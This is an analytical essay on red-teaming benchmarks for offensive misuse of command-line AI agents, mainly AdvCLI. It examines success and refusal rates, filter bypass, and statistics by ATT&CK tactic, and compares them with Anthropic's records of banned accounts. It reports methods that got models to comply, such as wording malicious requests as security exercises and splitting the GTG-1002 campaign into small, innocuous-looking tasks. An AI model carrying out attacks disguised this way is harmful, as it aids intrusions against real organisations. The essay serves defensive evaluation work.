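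The samples are small, and Luo and colleagues give no margins of error. Yang and colleagues (2026) do better in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, where they give the counts behind each rate and a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that works reasonably well in small samples. For one group of attacks they report 74 successes in 96, or 77.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 67.7 to 84.4.

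The same calculation for the attack chains gives a success rate of 2 to 24 per cent for GPT-4o in OpenClaw and 17 to 50 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. These ranges overlap, so the ranking by ASR is uncertain. Among the chains each agent started, the ranges are 3 to 34 per cent for GPT-4o and 56 to 98 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. These do not overlap, so the evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was better at completing the chains it started is stronger, even with only nine chains.

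### Does naming the technique help?

Agents succeeded 21.68 percentage points more often on technique-guided tasks than on direct ones. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge of techniques makes the threat worse. That may well be true, but the gap does not measure the effect of that knowledge, because the 40 direct and 74 guided tasks are not matched pairs.

In the first version, 14 of the 15 pairs with results for both kinds of task did better on the guided ones. But every pair faced the same two sets of tasks, so nearly all of them would show this advantage if the guided set happened to be easier or less alarming.

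The identity from the previous part also makes the claim look weaker. The guided tasks had a higher BSR and a higher success rate once started. If we hold each factor at its average to calculate the other's share, the difference in starting accounts for about 16 of the 21.68 points and the difference in finishing for about 5.5. Most of the gap therefore comes from agents being more likely to start the guided tasks. If a named technique mainly supplied know-how, we should instead see most of the difference in how often agents finish the tasks they start.

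With matched pairs, the designer could compare the results goal by goal. Suppose one agent produced these results on 40 goals (the numbers are invented):

| | Direct request succeeds | Direct request fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Guided request succeeds** | 8 | 11 |
| **Guided request fails** | 2 | 19 |

The guided form produced 19 successes and the other form 10, a difference of 22.5 percentage points. Results were the same in both forms for 27 goals, so the comparison rests on the other 13, of which 11 succeeded only in the guided form and 2 only in the other. If the form made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

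The designer could then check whether the agent mostly refused the direct form of those 11 goals or mostly tried and failed. Refusals would be relevant to the people who train models to refuse, while failures would support Luo and colleagues' concern about attackers with some knowledge.

### The conditions of a run

Results for the same model can vary a lot with the framework it runs in. In the first version, Gemini 2.5 Flash started 62 of the 74 technique-guided tasks in the ReAct framework and completed 34. In AutoGPT, which adds a step for reflecting on its work, the model started 28 and completed 8.

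Claude Opus 4.1 seems to show a similar effect in Cursor's two products, completing 62.16 per cent of guided tasks in Cursor CLI and 39.19 per cent in Cursor IDE. The IDE figure needs checking because the ASR and BSR, 39.19 and 56.76 per cent, are identical to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI, and the first version had no guided result for Opus 4.1 in Cursor IDE. The match could be a coincidence, but somebody may have copied the wrong row, so Gemini 2.5 Flash is the safer example.

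AdvCLI also instructs the frameworks differently. OpenClaw and OpenAI's Agents SDK get standing instructions to carry out every step and ask the user nothing. Claude Code and the Cursor products get a description of the shell tool without that order. A run that ends with a clarifying question doesn't count as a bypass, so the order alone could raise the BSR of OpenClaw and the Agents SDK. A fair comparison would give every framework the same standing instructions or test each product as sold.

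Limits on run length also affect the score. The first version of AdvCLI stopped each attempt after 30 rounds. In Kassianik and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 made about 21 tool calls per run and DeepSeek V4 Flash made about 145, so a limit like AdvCLI's would hardly affect GPT-5.5 but would severely restrict DeepSeek. Spending limits also affect some models more than others. When Kassianik and colleagues replayed completed runs as if each had stopped at $0.80, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 74.4 to 55.6 per cent, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 94.0 to 91.5 per cent.

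Some of AdvCLI's apparent inability has a similar cause. Luo and colleagues analysed failures on 16 tasks and found that 57.5 per cent of those in ReAct happened because the agent's output was cut off while it was writing or repairing a long program. A higher output limit might have turned some of these into successes. Only 5 per cent of the failures came from not knowing how to use a tool.

The account and the wording of the request also affect scores. The GPT-5.6 results before and after verification show how much a score may depend on the account. Presenting a harmful request as a security exercise raised AdvCLI's success rates by almost ten percentage points on average, though not in every case.

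Luo and colleagues publish the software versions, so readers can see how old the test conditions are. The versions range from a Cursor CLI build of September 2025 to an OpenClaw release of April 2026. A vendor can change its standing instructions or tools in any update, so each score applies to a specific version of the framework as well as of the model.

### Five attempts

GPT-4o in ReAct completed 38 of the 74 guided tasks at the first attempt, or 51.35 per cent, and 62 within five attempts, or 83.78 per cent. Repetition clearly helps an attacker, but less than simple arithmetic would suggest. If every task had the same 51.35 per cent chance of success each time, five attempts would give:

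1 − (1 − 0.5135)⁵ = 0.97

That would leave about two tasks unsolved, but GPT-4o left twelve. The tasks evidently differ in difficulty, and GPT-4o probably couldn't have solved some of them however often it tried. Because of this difference in difficulty, a single-attempt score isn't enough to calculate ASR@5.

The bypass rates show that most of GPT-4o's improvement came from tasks it had already tried and failed. In the first version's results, it started 68 tasks on the first attempt and 73 within five, so it had initially refused at most 5 of the 24 newly completed tasks and had tried and failed at least 19. Extra attempts did not overcome Claude Sonnet 4's refusals in the same framework. It started 40 tasks whether it had one attempt or five, and its completed tasks rose only from 28 to 31.

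Repeated attempts also give the verifier more chances to make an error. If it wrongly passes 5 per cent of failed attempts, and the errors are independent, an agent that never succeeds has a 23 per cent chance of at least one pass in five attempts (1 − 0.95⁵). The designer should manually review successes that appear only once in five attempts, since they are the most likely to be false.

ASR@5 suits an attacker who can fail four times without consequences. This is realistic for an employee working on a copy of a system, but less so on a live network, where a failed attempt may raise an alarm or break the target. AdvCLI's attempts are independent, so the agent doesn't have to deal with damage from earlier attempts, but it also can't learn from them, whereas a human attacker could give it the error messages. A benchmark should report the one-attempt and five-attempt figures together, as the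 first version did.

Repeated attempts are no substitute for more tasks, because attempts at the same chain tend to have similar results. Five attempts at each of 26 chains make 130 runs but still cover only 26 chains. Kassianik and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty by resampling whole challenges, keeping all three runs of each together. This gives GPT-5.5's 94.0 per cent on Cybench an interval from 87.2 to 99.2 per cent.

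### Filters in front of the agent

A company can also use a filter, a separate classifier that blocks requests that look harmful before the agent sees them. Luo and colleagues tested two filters on the technique-guided requests, Meta's LLaMA Guard 4 and OpenAI's Moderation API. They report bypass rates of 28.75 per cent for LLaMA Guard 4 and 83.75 per cent for the Moderation API. Here, bypass means only that a request got past the filter, since no agent was involved.

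Luo and colleagues write that LLaMA Guard 4 failed to block most of the requests, but a bypass rate of 28.75 per cent means that it blocked 71.25 per cent. Either the conclusion is wrong or 28.75 per cent is really the share that the filter blocked. Until the team corrects the error, the result cannot support any claim about LLaMA Guard 4. The figure for OpenAI's filter agrees with the text, so it is reasonable to say that most of the requests got past that filter.

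Neither percentage is possible with 74 requests. The nearest possible rates to 28.75 per cent are 28.38 (21 requests) and 29.73 (22). Both published figures are exact for 80 requests (23 and 67). In the first version's experiment with disguised requests, the guided results are also multiples of one-eightieth. The team probably ran both tests on an earlier set of 80 guided tasks and cut it to 74 later. If so, the filter results don't describe the published benchmark and can't safely be compared with the agents' scores on the 74 tasks.

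Readers can quickly check the success rates reported for any benchmark. A rate over N single attempts must equal a whole number divided by N, so a percentage that doesn't match such a fraction suggests a different set of tasks, a missing run or a typing error.

Filters, like agents, also need testing on a matching set of legitimate requests, because a filter strict enough to block AdvCLI's guided requests may block administrators' requests too.

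In the first version, the team also tried a self-reminder, a note in the prompt telling the model to behave responsibly. It made no significant difference to LLaMA 4 Maverick in either ReAct or AutoGPT. The reminder might work better on a more cautious model, since LLaMA 4 Maverick had started 97 per cent of the guided tasks in ReAct without it.

### What a success costs

Luo and colleagues report no costs, although an attacker with a small budget may care more about the price of a success than about the success rate. The calculation has to include the runs that failed:

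cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

At AdvCLI's average success rates, agents needed about 2.2 runs per success on technique-guided tasks and 5.4 on attack chains. Attack chains also likely take more steps per run, so the gap in cost per success is probably larger than the gap in runs.

Kassianik and colleagues did record costs, in July 2026 and the two months before, with a limit of $2.10 per run in most tests. Their published cost per solve seems to divide the cost of all three passes through Cybench by the number of challenges solved in an average pass. (Opus 4.8's total of $94.58 can't cover a single pass of 39 runs, because the average would then exceed the limit.) Dividing by every successful run gives figures about a third as high:

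| Model | Success rate | Refused runs | Published cost per solve | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before verification | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 | $0.14 |

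By either method, price was not a serious obstacle to solving these challenges. Sol looks like the cheapest model only because refusals cost almost nothing and the few runs it accepted were short. Cost comparisons therefore need to account for refusals, since a low price doesn't help an attacker who needs a particular task done if the model refuses to start it.

The cost figures cover only model use, not the test machines or the time of whoever writes the requests and reads the results. They also count every correct flag as a solve. If 31 per cent of the flags were unsupported, as Milner and colleagues found for Cybench, GPT-5.5's cost per genuine solve would rise from $0.39 to about $0.56.

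Cybench challenges are puzzles with a hidden answer, so these prices don't apply to ATT&CK tasks. An AdvCLI team could work out its own prices by logging the tokens used in every run, including refused runs. It would need to record the cost of repeated attempts separately. After its first pass, GPT-4o in ReAct still had 36 guided tasks to complete. Four more tries at each would have meant up to 144 runs for 24 more successes, or up to six runs per success, compared with about two in the first pass.

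## Reading the scores tactic by tactic

Luo and colleagues also give success rates under each ATT&CK tactic for eight of their framework-model pairs, because a security team can't tell from a single success rate for the 74 technique-guided tasks which kinds of attack to worry about. Six of the pairs are GPT-4o, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, each in both ReAct and OpenClaw. The other two are GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Agents SDK and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code.

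Averaged over the eight pairs, the success rate was highest for Credential Access, at 56.82 per cent. It was 32.81 per cent for Command and Control and 30.00 per cent for Exfiltration. The paper doesn't give the number of tasks behind each rate, but you can work it out from the percentages. The last column below is the paper's own count of how often each tactic occurs in the tasks.

| Tactic | Average ASR | Successes ÷ runs | Tasks implied | Occurrences printed |
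|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential Access | 56.82% | 50 of 88 | 11 | 24 |
| Defense Evasion | 45.43% | 149 of 328 | 41 | 92 |
| Execution | 43.75% | 21 of 48 | 6 | 12 |
| Privilege Escalation | 39.47% | 60 of 152 | 19 | 48 |
| Persistence | 34.50% | 69 of 200 | 25 | 50 |
| Command and Control | 32.81% | 42 of 128 | 16 | 38 |
| Exfiltration | 30.00% | 12 of 40 | 5 | 18 |
| Collection | 18.75% | 3 of 16 | 2 | 4 |
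| Initial Access | 12.50% | 1 of 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Lateral Movement | 12.50% | 1 of 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | | 408 of 1,016 | 127 | 294 |

### Recovering the counts

The Credential Access rates for the eight pairs run from 18.18 to 81.82 per cent, and all are multiples of one-eleventh, so the smallest number of tasks that fits is 11. There could be 22, but then all eight pairs would have to have completed an even number of them, which is unlikely. The same method gives the other counts. Defense Evasion must have 41 tasks, because the next number that fits is 82 and there are only 74 tasks in total. The counts of one are the least certain, since two tasks that always had the same result would look like one.

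These counts also show that the breakdown leaves out the 26 attack chains. Every chain includes lateral movement, yet the Lateral Movement column has only one task. The chains contain most of AdvCLI's evidence about that tactic, but their published scores are for whole chains, not individual steps.

The paper's own count comes to 294, more than twice the 127 implied by the success rates. All ten of its figures are even, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times, and halving them gives the implied number of tasks for Persistence, Execution, Collection and Initial Access. Perhaps somebody counted everything twice. For the other six tactics, half the printed figure is still too high, by 20 labels in total. This excess could come from counting techniques instead of tasks, so that a task with two techniques under one tactic counts as two. It could also come from an older set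 of tasks, because the first version of the paper prints the same ten figures. Luo and colleagues could settle this by publishing the labels for each task. Until then, 127 is the right total for interpreting the success rates, because it is derived from them.

### One task in several columns

The 74 tasks have 127 tactic labels, an average of about 1.7 each, so one completed task can raise an agent's score on several tactics. Completing the Port Knocking task, for example, adds 2.4 points to the Defense Evasion score, 4 to Persistence and 6.25 to Command and Control. GPT-4o in ReAct completed 38 tasks, which count as 59 successes across the tactics.

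Adding up the columns therefore exaggerates how much the agent did. Comparing them is also risky, since two columns may have similar scores only because they share many tasks. The tasks GPT-4o completed in ReAct had 1.55 labels on average, and those it didn't complete had 1.89. Tasks with several labels may be harder, which would lower the score of every column they appear in.

A designer can deal with this by splitting each task's credit among its tactics. A task with three tactics would add a third of a task to each of its three columns, and the columns would add up to 74. The designer could also report a second score for each tactic, using only the tasks with no other label. That score would include even fewer tasks, but it would show whether the shared tasks caused a high or low result.

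The breakdown has no column for Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Discovery or Impact, so it doesn't show how well agents perform them. It also has no column for Defense Impairment, because any tasks that belong there are still grouped under Defense Evasion.

### Why Credential Access came out highest

Luo and colleagues suggest that stealing credentials resembles auditing. Administrators search machines for exposed passwords and test whether employees have chosen weak ones, so an agent might mistake a request to steal credentials for part of an audit.

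The explanation is plausible, but the breakdown gives only success rates, which don't show how willing agents were to attempt the tasks. It is equally plausible that the credential tasks were easier. AdvCLI's passwords are weak and its machines come with password-guessing tools, which would help any agent that agreed to try.

Luo and colleagues could first test their explanation with data they already have by publishing the bypass rate for each tactic. If credential tasks' resemblance to auditing is the reason, agents should start them unusually often. If the tasks are merely easy, agents should start them about as often as other tasks but finish more of those they start.

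A new experiment would give stronger evidence if it presented each credential task twice, once as an audit and once as a theft, with the same machine, starting rights and success check. Doing the same for Persistence would show whether the audit wording matters more for credentials or helps with everything. Administrators who haven't seen the results could also rate how much each of the 74 requests resembles their normal work, to test whether the ratings predict which tasks agents start.

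Presenting requests as security exercises raised the average for Credential Access by 10.2 points, compared with 13.2 for Privilege Escalation, 13.0 for Persistence and 11.0 for Defense Evasion. The smaller increase may mean that credential requests already looked like audits, so calling them exercises made less difference. But the gaps between these increases are small, and an average that starts higher has less room to rise.

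The ranking also varies between agents. If we leave out the two tactics with only one task each, Credential Access ranked first for only four of the eight pairs. Both GPT-4o pairs did better on Execution, Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion than on Credential Access. Opus 4.7 completed 2 of 11 Credential Access tasks, a lower rate than on Exfiltration. A company deploying one of these agents would therefore learn more from that agent's row than from the average.

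### How much 2 out of 11 can show

Opus 4.7 completed 2 of the 11 credential tasks, but it might easily have completed one or four of a different 11. A confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The interval most people learn first, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −5 to 41 per cent for 2 out of 11, even though a success rate can't be negative. The problem is worse when an agent fails every task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that the interval then shrinks to exactly zero, as though a few failures had proved that success was impossible.

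Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true success rate. It was too narrow even with 100 questions: intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time. The Wilson interval performed well in the same tests, including with very few questions. Its formula is:

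[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 2 out of 11, p is 0.182 and the formula becomes:

(0.356 ± 0.287) ÷ 1.349 = 0.05 to 0.48

So the result is consistent with an underlying success rate of about 5 to 48 per cent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a quick way to check this by hand, which is to add two successes and two failures and then use the ordinary formula. This turns 2 out of 11 into 4 out of 15 and gives a range of 4 to 49 per cent.

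The table applies the Wilson formula to all of Opus 4.7's results. Its last column gives the successes when the same requests were presented as security exercises.

| Tactic | Successes | 95% interval | Successes as an "exercise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 1 of 1 | 21–100% | 0 |
| Execution | 1 of 6 | 3–56% | 3 |
| Persistence | 4 of 25 | 6–35% | 12 |
| Privilege Escalation | 2 of 19 | 3–31% | 9 |
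| Defense Evasion | 11 of 41 | 16–42% | 20 |
| Credential Access | 2 of 11 | 5–48% | 7 |
| Lateral Movement | 0 of 1 | 0–79% | 0 |
| Collection | 0 of 2 | 0–66% | 0 |
| Exfiltration | 1 of 5 | 4–62% | 1 |
| Command and Control | 5 of 16 | 14–56% | 5 |

Opus 4.7's reported scores range from 0 to 100 per cent, but all ten intervals include an underlying rate of 25 per cent. The results are therefore not evidence that it was better at one tactic than another.

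Some differences are large enough to take seriously. GPT-5.4 completed 7 of 11 credential tasks (interval 35 to 85 per cent) but 2 of 25 Persistence tasks (2 to 25 per cent). It was probably more likely to complete AdvCLI's credential tasks than its Persistence tasks, but the result doesn't show whether it refused the credential tasks less often or was better at them.

Anyone who searches all the columns for such differences will also find false ones. Ten tactics make 45 pairs for each agent, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about two of those pairs would appear to differ even if the agent were equally good at every tactic. *AusClinBench* (2026), a medical benchmark that compares 378 pairs of models, uses a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each difference as the number of comparisons grows. The simplest protection for an ATT&CK benchmark is for its designers to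 choose which tactics to compare before the first run.

Luo and colleagues single out Opus 4.7's rise from 2 to 7 credential tasks as a particularly strong effect of the exercise wording. Because the agent faced the same 11 tasks both times, the right test counts the tasks whose result changed. In the case most favourable to their claim, five tasks changed from failure to success and none changed from success to failure. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6 per cent of the time, so the evidence for an effect on credential tasks is suggestive at best. The evidence for an effect on Opus 4.7 overall is much stronger, since the agent completed 21 more of the 74 tasks with the exercise wording.

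Columns with few tasks remain a problem even when the agents are pooled. The 50 successes in 88 credential runs still come from only 11 tasks, so putting 88 into the Wilson formula would make the interval too narrow. Resampling whole tasks is better, as it is for repeated attempts, though 11 tasks are few even for that.

*AusClinBench* notes two limits of its own intervals that also apply to this one. They treat its questions as a sample of those its author would write, not of clinical practice, and they don't include variation between runs of the same model. Here, the range of 5 to 48 per cent is for credential tasks like the ones this team wrote, and an intruder's credential work may be quite different. Each task was also run only once, so the range doesn't include variation between runs.

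### The trouble with averaging tactics

Luo and colleagues' overall average of 32.65 per cent, taken across all eight pairs, gives each of the ten tactics the same weight, whether it has 41 tasks or one. Collection, Initial Access and Lateral Movement together have only 4 of the 127 labels but 30 per cent of the weight. Without these three tactics, the average is 40.4 per cent.

The effect on a single agent can be larger. Opus 4.7's average over the ten tactics is 23.9 per cent, but without the one Initial Access task it drops to 15.5. The distortion is worst when someone compares the two ways of wording the requests:

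| Opus 4.7's average | Ordinary wording | Exercise wording | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tactics, equal weight | 23.9% | 30.9% | 7.0 |
| Nine tactics, without Initial Access | 15.5% | 34.3% | 18.8 |
| All 127 labels, equal weight | 21.3% | 44.9% | 23.6 |

Opus 4.7's score on the 74 tasks rose by 28.4 points, four times the increase shown in the first row. The agent completed the single Initial Access task under the ordinary wording but failed it under the other wording, which took ten points off the ten-tactic average. Completing eight more Persistence tasks added back only 3.2 points. The wording had a large effect on Opus 4.7, but the first row alone makes it look modest.

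The headline figure should be the share of tasks completed, because each task then counts once. Weighting every tactic equally makes sense only if each has a reasonable number of tasks and the reader cares about them all equally. Even then, the designer should show how the average changes when each tactic is left out in turn, so that readers can see whether any single tactic strongly affects the result.

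### Why a coloured matrix misleads

Security teams often display their defences by colouring in the cells of the ATT&CK matrix. Doing the same with an agent's scores would give the strongest colours to the cells with the least evidence. A cell with one task can only show 0 or 100 per cent after one attempt, so it always gets a colour from one end of the scale. In AdvCLI's breakdown for the eight pairs, every 0 and every 100 comes from Collection, Initial Access or Lateral Movement.

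For Opus 4.7, the map would show Initial Access in the most alarming colour and Lateral Movement in the most reassuring one, each based on a single run. A company that relied on the colours might spend money guarding the network's entrance and neglect movement between machines, even though the Lateral Movement result is consistent with a rate as high as 79 per cent.

Colouring individual techniques would be worse. AdvCLI has 77 techniques and 74 technique-guided tasks, so a typical technique probably has only one or two tasks. Techniques also vary widely in how much they cover. Red Canary, a security company, gives the example of PowerShell, a programming language that ATT&CK lists as a technique and that intruders can use for nearly every tactic. One task would colour the PowerShell cell as fully as the cell for a technique with only one known method.

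*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes how MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense handles the same problem for defenders. The centre divides a technique into *implementations*, ways of carrying it out that differ in what happens on the machine. For instance, an intruder can create a scheduled task on Windows through a script or by editing the registry directly. If a company's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, the company reports 2/8 instead of colouring the cell green.

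A benchmark could adopt this fraction to report how many of a technique's known implementations its tasks test, alongside how many of those tasks the agent completed. If a technique has eight known implementations and the benchmark tests one, an agent that completes that task has a success rate of 100 per cent on one-eighth of the known ways to carry out the technique. The fraction can still overstate coverage if the catalogue misses some implementations, but reporting it makes readers much less likely to mistake a high success rate for mastery of the technique.

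Designers who still want a coloured matrix should print the number of tasks in every cell, use grey for tactics without tasks, and leave cells with few tasks uncoloured. Ten tasks is a reasonable minimum, although the interval for 2 out of 11 shows that even this is low. With that minimum, AdvCLI would have five coloured columns.

### What to print beside each score

A tactic score needs enough detail for someone else to recalculate it and see why the agent failed. The following template uses Opus 4.7's Credential Access score as an example.

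| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ATT&CK release | Not stated; probably version 17.1 |
| Tactic and identifier | Credential Access, TA0006 |
| Framework, model and wording | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7, ordinary wording |
| Tasks in this cell | 11 (inferred) |
| Tasks that also count under another tactic | Not published |
| Total tasks and labels in the benchmark's breakdown | 74 tasks, 127 labels (inferred) |
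| Attempts at each task | 1 |
| Refused or took no action | Not published |
| Started and failed | Not published |
| Succeeded | 2 |
| Success rate and 95% interval | 18%, from 5% to 48% |

AdvCLI may use ATT&CK version 17.1, but this is a guess based on dates. MITRE's *Version History* lists that version as current from April to 27 October 2025, and the first AdvCLI paper came out that October. The team could also have downloaded an earlier release.

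The score doesn't separate refusals from failures, which matters most to anyone deciding how to respond to it. The rise to seven successes under the exercise wording suggests that Opus 4.7 refused at least some of the nine credential tasks it didn't complete. Luo and colleagues can check this by counting the refusals in their saved transcripts.

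## Comparing the benchmark with recorded intrusions

A high score on AdvCLI matters more if its tasks resemble what attackers ask AI to do. ATT&CK alone isn't enough to check this, because its entries describe what intruders do, mostly without indicating whether they used AI. Benchmark designers also need records of how people have misused AI, and the companies that run the models hold most of those records.

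### What 832 banned accounts did

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts, and the study includes only those with enough detail to show which techniques the person used. For each account, the researchers summarised the activity, picked out the behaviours and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. They recorded 13,873 observed actions, which covered all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. About 1 per cent of them belong to the matrix for mobile phones.

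The average account has 16.7 of these observations (13,873 ÷ 832), and the median account used 16 different techniques. These figures are so close that the team probably counted each technique once per account, however often the person used it. If so, the totals measure how many people wanted help with a technique, but are a poor measure of how much they used it.

Most people wanted help with preparation. The most common purpose was malware development (560 accounts, or 67.3 per cent), followed by disguising files or code (64.7 per cent), taking data from a local machine (55.9 per cent) and impairing security tools (54.9 per cent). Only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used Claude for Lateral Movement.

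Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It adds scores for the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in one makes the total zero. Somebody who built working malware with clear malicious intent but had no known victim would then appear to pose no risk. Adding the components avoids this. The total measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

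The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. The team acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. Activity also shifted from phishing towards work inside networks. Phishing fell by 8.6 per cent and Develop Capabilities, which includes writing malware, by 12 per cent. Account Discovery (finding out which accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9 per cent, and Automated Exfiltration by 6.2 per cent.

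If these are relative changes, as the wording suggests, a technique that occurred 100 times in the first half would have occurred about 109 times in the second. That is a small shift, and the team also reports that the balance between early and late tactics stayed stable over the year. Risk scores rose much more, but that increase depends on Anthropic's own scoring method.

### What one provider can see

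The study leaves out attackers who escaped detection, used another company's model or ran a model on their own computers. Detection probably affects the mix of techniques too, because a request for malware looks malicious, while a request to list the accounts on a server looks like administration. An attacker who made only the second kind of request might never have been banned. Anthropic also sees only the part of an operation that passes through Claude, so an attacker who moved between machines by hand would not count under Lateral Movement.

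Security companies that investigate victims' networks can fill some of these gaps. Trend Micro tracks a group that broke into government bodies with the help of an AI agent, and has identified a second campaign against financial organisations in Brazil. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes two AI-assisted campaigns in Latin America. In one, the intruders hosted their own chat interface for language models on the machines they used for the operation. These reports confirm that AI-assisted intrusions happen outside Anthropic's records, but they cover too few campaigns to show how common each technique is.

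### Two distributions

Anthropic used version 18 of ATT&CK and AdvCLI used an earlier release, so both have the single Defense Evasion tactic that version 19 split. The table compares the tactics for which Guru and colleagues give a share in their text. AdvCLI's 74 technique-guided tasks have 127 tactic labels, a count inferred from its published success rates. The AdvCLI figures are shares of that total.

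| Tactic | Share of Anthropic's observations | Share of AdvCLI's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion | Largest of any tactic, above 8.7% | 32.3% |
| Exfiltration | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Impact | 2.8% | 0% |
| Privilege Escalation | 2.4% | 15.0% |
| Lateral Movement | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Defense Evasion has the largest share in both AdvCLI and the recorded intrusions. Privilege Escalation has a far larger share in AdvCLI, and the gap widens if we include the 26 attack chains, which all involve Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. If each chain added one label for each of these two tactics and no others, Privilege Escalation's share would rise to 25 per cent and Lateral Movement's to 15 per cent. So AdvCLI concentrates on later, more difficult work than most of the banned accounts were doing.

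The largest difference is that AdvCLI has no tasks under Resource Development, where ATT&CK puts malware development. But the labels make this difference look larger than it is. The hidden program in the Port Knocking task is malware by any ordinary definition. AdvCLI's designers labelled what the program does on the victim's server, while Anthropic's team often had evidence only that somebody had asked for a program. A designer should read some of the cases behind the labels before concluding that two sets of activity differ.

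Some of Anthropic's findings support AdvCLI's design. About 80 per cent of the accounts misused Claude Code, so command-line agents were a sensible choice. Attacks on Active Directory and cloud systems were less common in the data than in real attacks generally, so AdvCLI's lack of both matters less for testing current misuse of AI. But more than half of the accounts sought help with impairing security tools, and AdvCLI's network has no endpoint protection to impair. The study also gives no figure for malicious insiders, the attackers AdvCLI assumes.

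### Weighting by frequency

A designer could use such records to make the overall score reflect recorded misuse. Each tactic's success rate would count in proportion to how often attackers use that tactic:

weighted score = Σ(wₜ × sₜ) ÷ Σwₜ

Here sₜ is the agent's success rate on tactic t, and wₜ is the tactic's share of recorded activity. Three tactics have both a share stated in the text of Anthropic's study and an average success rate in AdvCLI (given in parentheses): Privilege Escalation (39.47 per cent), Exfiltration (30.00 per cent) and Lateral Movement (12.50 per cent).

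| Weighting | Combined success rate |
|---|---|
| Equal weight for each tactic | 27.3% |
| Anthropic's frequencies | 31.8% |
| AdvCLI's number of labels | 36.5% |

The same runs therefore give results more than nine points apart. None of the three scores measures typical misuse, because these tactics make up only 5.9 per cent of Anthropic's observations. The formula rescales the weights to 100 per cent, which hides the share of recorded activity for which the benchmark has no tasks. A designer who uses the formula should also publish that share.

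Weights for other techniques are available from Anthropic's interactive version of the matrix, which can show the share of banned accounts that used each technique, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic LLM ATT&CK Navigator* (2026). But the weights depend heavily on whether they are based on accounts or observations. Lateral Movement appears in 6.5 per cent of the accounts but only 0.7 per cent of the observations. Weighting also can't make up for a tactic with too few tasks.

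A tactic's frequency also doesn't measure its severity. A person who asks for malware may never use it, while someone moving through a hospital's network can already do serious damage. Weighting tactics by observations would make Lateral Movement almost irrelevant to the score, although the 54 accounts that used it had an average ARiES score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

Multiplying each frequency by the average ARiES score would hardly help. Lateral Movement's weight would rise by about a fifth (56.4 ÷ 46.8 = 1.21), from 0.7 to about 0.8 per cent. The score is also partly circular as a measure of severity, since using a model for work inside a victim's network probably raises both the model's contribution and the potential impact. Guru and colleagues checked for circularity in one component, technical skill, and found that removing it barely changed the ranking of accounts.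 They don't report the same check for Lateral Movement.

Typical misuse and severe attacks are better measured separately. A frequency-weighted score can estimate how an agent would respond to the usual mix of misuse. For severe attacks, the designer can choose a set of tasks with serious consequences before testing and report those results separately, however rare the attacks are.

### One campaign, two lists

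The operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how much a list of techniques can miss. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and links to the Chinese state, used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

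The group connected Claude Code to penetration-testing tools, split the attack into small tasks and told Claude it was helping a security company with defensive tests. Claude then ran the tools, interpreted the results and chose what to do next. People still made some of the important decisions. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the catalogue's entry on the operation, notes that an operator reviewed and approved a summary of the collected data before exfiltration.

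GTG-1002 received the maximum ARiES score of 100, but it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. Across the whole study, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, so it accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the score (0.27²). The number also differed little by skill. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's summary, gives averages of about 16 techniques for the least skilled people and 20 for the most skilled. These results are a reason not to treat the number of techniques an agent can perform in a benchmark as a measure of how dangerous it is.

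Even the list of techniques is uncertain. MITRE's entry has 26 techniques and sub-techniques, while Anthropic counts 30. MITRE's entry omits at least three from Anthropic's list, including two for lateral movement (moving between machines), although its description of the campaign mentions lateral movement. MITRE relied on published reports, while Anthropic could see the accounts. A designer who based a benchmark's weights on MITRE's list would conclude that the campaign involved no lateral movement.

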